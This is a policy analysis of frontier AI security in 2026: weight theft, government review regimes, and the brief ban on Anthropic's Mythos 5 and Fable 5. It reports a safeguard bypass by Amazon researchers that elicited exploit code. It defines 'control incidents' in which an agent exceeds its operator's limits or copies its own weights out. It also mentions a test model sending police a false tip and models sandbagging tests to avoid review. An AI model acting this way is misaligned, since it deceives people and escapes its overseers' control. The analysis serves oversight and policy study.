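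Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much detecting unauthorized access can depend on luck. In April, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks and had given access to Mythos for about two of them. Without the tip, Anthropic's record for those weeks would have looked cleaner, even though the unauthorized use had occurred. The company shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had taken weights.

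Records can also fail together with the safeguard they are meant to check. According to ai.rud.is, a single setting turned off both Anthropic's biological misuse filters for its data contractors and the log of what those filters would have caught, from May 2025 to April 2026. The absence of warnings during those eleven months was therefore not evidence that there had been no misuse. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. A similar fault in the monitoring of model weights could hide a theft, and there might be nothing comparable to review afterwards.

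Proving that no copy exists outside the company would mean searching every computer and storage device in the world. Police who seize a stolen drive can't establish that it held the only copy. A search for the exact file may also miss altered copies. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures for checking that an open-weight model matches the published original, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The same technique would not find a stolen model that the thief had retrained or compressed, because the file would no longer match the original.

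An inspector can partly check whether a model's weights have been stolen. If hardware has limited all outgoing network traffic to one megabit a second since the developer finished a one-terabyte model 30 days ago, at most about a third of a terabyte can have left over the network. An inspector who trusts the hardware can therefore rule out the theft of a complete, uncompressed copy by that route without relying on the developer's alarms. Theft on a hard drive needs other checks, and no comparable calculation exists for a leaked insight.

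Outsiders can check the safeguards more easily than the outcome. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has supported giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to test their safeguards, ProtoThema reported. The public currently sees much less. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its model weights but blacks out the caveats on six of them and doesn't reveal which six. That is understandable, since the caveats might help a thief, but it leaves readers unable to judge which controls work well.

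### The example of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is evidence that even strict security does not guarantee zero leakage. It had fenced sites, background checks, censored mail and strict rules about who could know what, and the wartime government could restrict its scientists' movements in ways that no AI company can. Secrets still leaked, most famously through the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

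Fuchs was a German refugee and a communist who had begun passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on Britain's bomb programme. He came to the United States with a group of British scientists at the end of 1943, and the Americans relied largely on Britain's clearance. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that scientists be free to discuss problems across departments, because he thought the work would otherwise be too slow. In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

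Fuchs was authorised to know most of what he passed on, so he did not need to get past the fences. He went undetected for years, until American codebreakers working on old Soviet messages found evidence that led to him in 1949. He confessed in January 1950. Another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, passed secrets independently of Fuchs. The public did not learn of it until the 1990s, and nobody prosecuted him. An official who reviewed Los Alamos in 1946 and found no sign of either man's spying could have honestly but wrongly reported that no secrets had leaked.

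The comparison is strongest for algorithmic insights, because Fuchs passed on know-how that fitted in his head and on a few sheets of paper. It is weaker for weights, because a terabyte is too large to memorise and a developer can use hardware limits to protect a file in ways that Los Alamos could not protect an idea. The project failed to achieve zero leakage, but this does not make security look pointless. There is no evidence that Germany or Japan obtained the design of the bomb, and the secrecy may well have helped.

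### Whether an unreachable target still helps

Supporters of zero leakage can accept all this and still defend the goal. A company that is allowed to lose a few secrets a year has no obvious reason to investigate the third leak, whereas under a zero target every leak calls for an explanation and a fix. A target can also direct research before anyone can meet it. RAND called SL5 impossible in 2024, and two years later it had a design that reached SL5 for a limited purpose. But SL5 is a list of specific measures against specific attackers, which gave engineers much more to work on than a bare demand for zero would have.

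The counterargument is that a zero target can discourage people from reporting leaks. If one known leak counts as failure, an employee who finds a stray copy of the weights has a reason to delete it quietly, and a manager has a reason not to look for others. Poor monitoring could then improve a company's record. Anthropic reported the contractors' access to Mythos and the eleven-month fault in its filters, and both reports made it look worse than a company that had found or disclosed nothing.

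Aviation offers a way to reduce this problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots to report mistakes and near misses, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The same approach may not work for AI companies, where some leaks are deliberate and a report may itself contain secrets. Nobody has measured whether a zero target makes AI developers more careful or more secretive. A government that adopts a zero target could at least punish concealment more severely than an accidental leak, so that the employee with the stray copy would risk more by deleting it than by reporting it.

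## How government and industry share the work

A government can punish concealment only if it can find out what happens inside private companies. Preventing leaks takes resources from both government and industry. The companies hold the models, the computers that run them and the records of who has used them, while the government has intelligence agencies, background checks and courts. But every official who receives a model to inspect is another person who could leak it.

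### What each side can do

A developer can see which employee opened a file, change the software that guards the weights and cut off access to a model within minutes. Officials would struggle to do this work themselves. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said CAISI, the government's testing centre, did not have the staff or computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

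The state also has legal powers that companies lack. An intelligence agency may learn from intercepted messages that a foreign service has approached an engineer, but a company cannot legally collect that kind of information. The state can look into an applicant's debts and foreign contacts before granting a security clearance, and it can make arrests and prosecute. OpenAI's own staff found the recorder in their conference room, for example, but needed the FBI to make an arrest. In November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases, including those involving foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

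*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), considers the case for leaving security to the companies. Developers already want to protect valuable property, and many can afford to do it well. But a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind a rival that doesn't. It also bears only part of the harm from a leak. If criminals use a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage.

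### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They described four approaches to governing the security of frontier AI and compared the security each would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and the burden on industry. They did not compare speed, so the speeds below are estimates based on the steps each approach needs.

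| Model | Speed | Coverage | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Slow: Congress has to pass a law and create a new institute | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, halts to training or release, public disclosure |
| Authorisation for federal use | Moderate: the White House budget office issues guidance, then procurement rules change | Developers that want federal customers | Loss of permission to serve federal agencies |
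| Industry certification | Uncertain: competitors have to agree on standards | Developers that join | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure |
| Self-regulation with government help | Fast: agreements can start at once | Developers that choose to cooperate | Market pressure only |

Under government-enforced standards, a developer's duties would depend on how much computing it used to train its model. A developer that used more than 10^26 operations would have to plan its defences against foreign states, undergo regular audits, let government testers attack its systems and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In RAND's example, the fine for the worst failures starts at $10 million and grows by perhaps $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion would reach the $100 million cap after 18 days. Some companies might find paying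 the fine cheaper than isolating their networks, so the government's power to halt training would probably worry them more.

The regulator would need to update the computing threshold regularly. If the historical trend in training efficiency continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take an eighth of that in two years and fall outside the strictest rules, unless the regulator lowers the threshold.

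Authorisation for federal use needs no new law, because the government can set conditions on what it buys. In RAND's example, a model that handles Secret or Top Secret data would need protection equivalent to SL5. But a developer can avoid the conditions by giving up federal customers, so conditions that are too strict would drive companies away.

Under industry certification, a consortium of developers and outside experts would write the standards and accredit auditors. Companies might take the rules more seriously if they helped write them, but they would have a reason to keep them lenient. Under self-regulation with government help, each company would choose its own practices, while agencies would share intelligence, stage test attacks and help vet staff. Mitch and colleagues rated self-regulation lowest for security and compliance.

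Zero leakage depends most on covering every developer of high-risk models, since one careless developer can cause a leak. Only government-enforced standards would bind them all, but these would take the longest to introduce. A government could rely on voluntary cooperation in the meantime.

### The American arrangement

The United States has mostly chosen self-regulation with government help. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The developers also provide versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who had removed them. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft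 already tests its own models, but told Gold that CAISI adds technical and national security expertise.

#### The June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, added a review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

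1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

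The 30 days therefore come before the first partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. A draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. In August the White House also told leading developers that it would exclude open-weight models from the programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

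Developers do not have to take part, and the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. But the order leaves agencies' existing powers under other laws intact, and in 2026 the government imposed compulsory limits on one company, Anthropic.

#### The NSA's influence

In practice, the NSA may have more power over releases than the word "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain what would have happened if a company had refused. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the lasting review system it creates. A company that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to agree to a request it could legally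 refuse. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that in August technology companies were suggesting ideas to keep their federal contracts coming.

VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

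Government also depends on industry. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's restricted model, during a dispute with the company, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

#### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI met Trump and signed a one-page accord. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including audits by outside firms and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House said an independent oversight committee should meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá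 umělou inteligenci?* (2026). This arrangement resembles RAND's industry certification but is looser, because a company that breaks its promise has no certificate to lose.

The Super Intelligence Force followed within days. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It adopted its charter on October 15. If its 120 days run from that date, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its recommendations are due in mid-February 2027 rather than at the start of the month. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

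The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. They introduced the term "control incident" for when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. A leak of model weights would be a control incident if an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions, and a cybersecurity incident if a hacker stole them.

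A company can report an incident quickly only if it detects it quickly. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). RAND's 72-hour limit would start when a company discovers an incident, so it might have cut a few days from the delay after Anthropic noticed, but it would not have shortened the two months before that.

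Officials have tried both threats and incentives to get companies to report. In October the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification, and its chair, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. A month later it urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

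Hoefer explains that without limits on liability, companies might keep quiet about incidents. A candid report helps others prevent the next incident, but it also gives a plaintiff or prosecutor a record of what the company knew and when. Limiting liability lowers the legal risk of reporting candidly, though it could also protect a company that was careless. Officials could reduce that drawback by limiting liability only for incidents that companies report promptly.

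### How cooperation widens the attack surface

Government reviewers add to a developer's attack surface just as partners do. The version of a model they receive can also be more dangerous than the one customers later use, because it may have weaker safeguards. A thief also gains most from stealing a model before it goes on sale.

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are sensible subjects, but the order gives no details. It does not set a security level, limit how many officials may use a model, or set a deadline for deleting a copy. It also does not require the government to tell a developer about a theft. The unpublished framework may fill these gaps.

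A developer could not sue to enforce the order, because it creates no rights against the government or its employees. The developer would have to rely on its own agreement or on other laws. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but that law does little to stop a foreign hacker.

The security risks depend on the kind of access. ExecutiveGov notes that the NSA could use a service that the company hosts or run the model in an environment the government controls. If the company hosts the model, the weights stay where they are, and the main new risk is that someone misuses a reviewer's account. If the government runs it, there is a second copy of the weights to guard. But the NSA's questions to a hosted service could reveal secret methods or weaknesses to the company.

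The order also encourages access well beyond the reviewers. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations need the help, but a small hospital is unlikely to guard its accounts as well as a large bank. Under another provision, a clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair. Someone who broke into it could steal details of unfixed flaws.

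Other plans involve more people and places. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, wants to run commercial models on some of the Pentagon's and NSA's most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The accord brings in outside auditors. Incident reports can also be sensitive, because a full account of a breach may show how to repeat it.

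Cooperation can still lower the total risk if it makes the developer safer. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a leak in a given year and government reviewers independently add a 1% chance. If intelligence warnings and test attacks cut the developer's own risk to 8%, the total drops from the original 10% to about 8.9% (1 − 0.92 × 0.99). If they cut it only to 9.5%, the total is about 10.4%, which exceeds the developer's original risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

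Government agencies can give AI companies much of the security help they need without receiving a model's weights. For example, they can warn a company about a spy, check an engineer's background or test a building's security. Limiting the government to this work might reduce the risk of leaks, but officials would then have to take the company's word for what a model can do, and might learn too late that it needed stronger protection.

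### The government's record with similar secrets

The hacking tools of American intelligence agencies are probably the closest comparison, since they are also dangerous software that a thief can copy. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, stole a large collection of the agency's tools. The CIA found out in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. An internal review estimated the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The higher figure is more than 20 times the size of the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

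The reviewers found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the CIA had no effective controls on removable storage. They also acknowledged that if the thief had passed the data to a foreign state and published nothing, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

The NSA lost hacking tools as well. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of them in 2016 and 2017, and the public still does not know how the group got them. North Korean hackers used one, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used it a month later in the NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it.

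According to VandeHei, however, officials and companies kept their 2026 discussions about weaknesses in encryption secret for months. This is a single case, and keeping a secret from newspapers is easier than keeping it from a foreign intelligence service. The White House had less success keeping its framework for reviewing models secret, since people it had briefed described parts of it to reporters.

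None of this establishes how often leaks happen, but it shows that classification and background checks do not reliably stop insiders. The companies' record, including the unauthorised use of Mythos, is no more reassuring. An NSA network may well protect weights better than the leading developers do, but even a well-guarded second copy adds some risk as long as the developer keeps its own.

### Voluntary cooperation or binding rules

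Clayton wants companies and government to have a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that does not hold developers back. A company may speak more openly about a model's dangers to an official who cannot refuse it a licence. Voluntary arrangements can also start quickly. The June order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, and few laws of similar importance pass that fast. Michael warned that if the public did not trust the companies, "535 legislators" might write rules that could "kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

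Early review helps developers too. They can learn of an official objection while a model is still easy to change, when fixing it costs less than withdrawing it from customers later. They may also hear about threats that only an intelligence agency can see.

Some company leaders nonetheless want binding rules. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Without a law, a careful company can lose business to a careless one. Amodei was mainly worried about AI escaping human control,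 but the same reasoning applies to theft. The evaluators he proposed would also gain insider access.

The companies agree less about the details. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the positions of five large developers and finds varied proposals without clear rules.

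David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. For example, a $20 million annual security programme takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% at one that earns $100 million.

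Mitch and colleagues share some of this concern. But a law against theft could limit its strictest rules to the models that take the most computing power to train, which would spare most of the companies Sacks has in mind. His objection is stronger against rules that cover every model.

Voluntary cooperation has quickly produced dozens of evaluations, but not strong security. OpenAI and Anthropic had made public commitments for years, yet the assessments reported in December 2026 still put both at or just below SL3. RAND thinks a law would achieve more, but it bases that judgement on other industries, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

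### The unpublished framework

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large AI companies, objects to the White House's decision not to publish the framework. Tucker reported that lawmakers have also criticised what they called an "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

There are good reasons to object. Companies that were not invited to the briefings cannot know what the government will expect of their next models, which gives the invited companies an advantage. Axios reported that allied governments were also unsure what to expect, and that it was unclear whether any could become trusted partners. Outside experts cannot check whether the rules on insider risk are adequate, and nobody outside the process can tell whether officials treat two similar models differently.

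The main argument against publishing the tests is that they would show attackers which abilities to look for, and perhaps which ones American officials cannot yet measure. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the published tasks to avoid the review. These are strong reasons to keep the benchmark classified, as the order requires.

Those reasons do much less to justify withholding the rest of the framework. The order does not require officials to keep it secret, and a hacker would learn very little from an account of who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can object. The White House set a precedent for publishing this much in 2017, when it released the rules agencies follow when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use, but kept individual decisions classified.

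It is harder to decide whether to publish the rules for protecting models during a review. Outsiders could find mistakes in published rules, but a precise description of the security measures would also help attackers. Officials could publish the required level of security and show the details to congressional committees in private.

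## The 2026 restrictions on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals everywhere from using two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a government licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It came ten days after President Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models, and it lasted 18 days. The episode is a rare test of a policy close to zero leakage.

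### From 50 partners to a public release

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Later that month it proposed adding about 70 organisations, and the White House objected. Officials told the company they were concerned about security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report. Some also shared the worry about computing power that Lowenkron and Anderson had reported. The security concern was understandable, since Anthropic was then investigating how an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos.

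Anthropic expanded access to Mythos anyway in early June, opening it to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). It is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection.

On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful hacking. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

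Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence for any transfer of either model to a foreign national and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by midnight.

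### When use at home counts as an export

The June order relied partly on the deemed-export rule, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as sending it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens controlled design files in San Francisco, the employer has exported the files to India under the rule. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born.

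The rule is based on the idea that people take knowledge home with them. That reasoning applies fairly well to model weights, but less well to most of Fable's users, who received only answers.

The Commerce Department had previously said that remote use of this kind was not an export, in opinions on cloud software issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

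Commerce's best reply may be that giving customers access to a model releases part of the technology, because they can extract some of the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same logic, ordinary use of a chatbot should not count as an export just because someone might distil it.

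The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he suggested that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to carry out cyberattacks. This would justify controls on those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

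Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his ban covered citizens of every country. Mayer Brown called that use of the rule unprecedented. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the ban, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### Why Anthropic switched off both models

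Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card may show where a customer is, but neither proves citizenship. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* gives the examples of internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that send requests to a model. If a bank in New York builds an assistant on Fable, Anthropic sees the bank's account but cannot tell that the employee using the assistant is Brazilian.

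Even a good check would have let in many unauthorised users. If 100 million foreigners tried to use Fable and the check wrongly admitted one in 1,000, there would be 100,000 unauthorised users, and the company might face penalties for each. Switching the model off was the only way to be sure of having none.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That argument holds for a file that anyone can copy, but Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the company cut off access worldwide within hours. The control worked badly, however, for restricting access by nationality.

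Sorting staff by nationality would have been easier for Mythos, because 150 known organisations could have checked their own employees given a few weeks, but they would then have had to split their teams. Lutnick later avoided this problem by approving organisations together with their foreign employees. That made the rule workable but implied that an employer's trustworthiness could matter more than an employee's nationality.

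### The disputed reasons

Lutnick's official reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He did not specify which military uses he had in mind. Two more specific reasons emerged over the next few days.

A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. If the suspicion was correct, the ban was partly a response to a serious leak, but the only public evidence for this allegation is one unnamed person's account.

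Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic has confirmed this, but the two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how Anthropic responded to it.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had reported the bypass and the government asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks said Amodei refused, and Tom's Hardware reported that officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Sacks compared the abilities the bypass unlocked to a cyber weapon.

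Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

The evidence on severity favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from people with some connection to the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic also says that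 CAISI, part of the department that imposed the ban, found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic's early account was incomplete, because its first statement did not mention the demonstration code.

Sacks's claim about Amodei has some independent support. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The two sides still disagree about whether he also refused to fix the bypass, and neither account has been independently confirmed.

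Neither reason fits the ban very well. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The bypass also gave no new reason to distrust Mythos partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. The suspicion about China would explain why Lutnick included Mythos, but not why he cut off Canadians. Export law may simply have been the fastest tool, since Commerce can impose a licence requirement by letter without the usual public consultation.

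Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban. Sacks denied any connection. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had been given an order backed by criminal penalties.

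### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

| Group | From June 12 | From June 26 | From July 1 |
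|---|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 under discussion |
| The public | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |

The June 26 letter did not change the restrictions on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable, which was built for the public. Restoring access to Mythos first makes sense if the government's main aim was to control who had access, since it could list the users of Mythos but not those of Fable.

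*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the June 30 letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

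Anthropic said that as part of the settlement it promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for research and quick warnings about significant bypasses. It also trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found.

### What the ban cost

Companies with access to Mythos were using it to find flaws in their systems and test new defences, and the ban interrupted this work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that defenders already had little time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of frontier models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Stamos that asked the government to reverse the ban.

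The letter's signatories wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders, but also that Mythos was not uniquely good at finding flaws, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The second claim weakens the first, because defenders lost less if other models could do the same work. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout and could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and New Statesman (2026) judged the disruption minimal. No published figures show how many flaws went unrepaired because of the ban. Most defenders probably lost a little, and those who had built their work around Mythos probably lost more.

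**Federal agencies.** In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, which the administration had been trying to give to agencies. Federal agencies were among the first to get it back. Some agencies may have lost little. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, two days before the ban, agency technology leaders were complaining that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain and use Mythos.

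For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use the company's best models. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He also thought that lasting controls would make it hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad. Gloster warned that broad restrictions could split security teams, slow repairs and push people towards workarounds that are harder to monitor. The ban ended too soon to test most of these predictions.

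Foreign governments and partners lost access for longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, more than two months after the controls ended, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI. The company did not explain that decision, so it is unclear whether the June ban influenced it.

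Allied politicians were more worried about the precedent than about the 18 days. Figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure that their countries needed to control better, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Chatham House argued that excluding allied safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence about shared risks. If allies respond by building their own models or adopting Chinese ones, the US could lose some control over who has advanced AI.

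The new classifier affects ordinary users because it more often mistakes harmless coding and debugging requests for dangerous ones. When this happens, Fable's users see a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This problem continued after the ban ended.

### Whether it stopped a leak

There is no public evidence that the ban stopped a leak. If a China-linked group had been using Mythos through Anthropic's service, the shutdown would have interrupted its access, but the group would have kept the answers it had already collected. The government may hold classified evidence of a greater benefit, but it has not described any.

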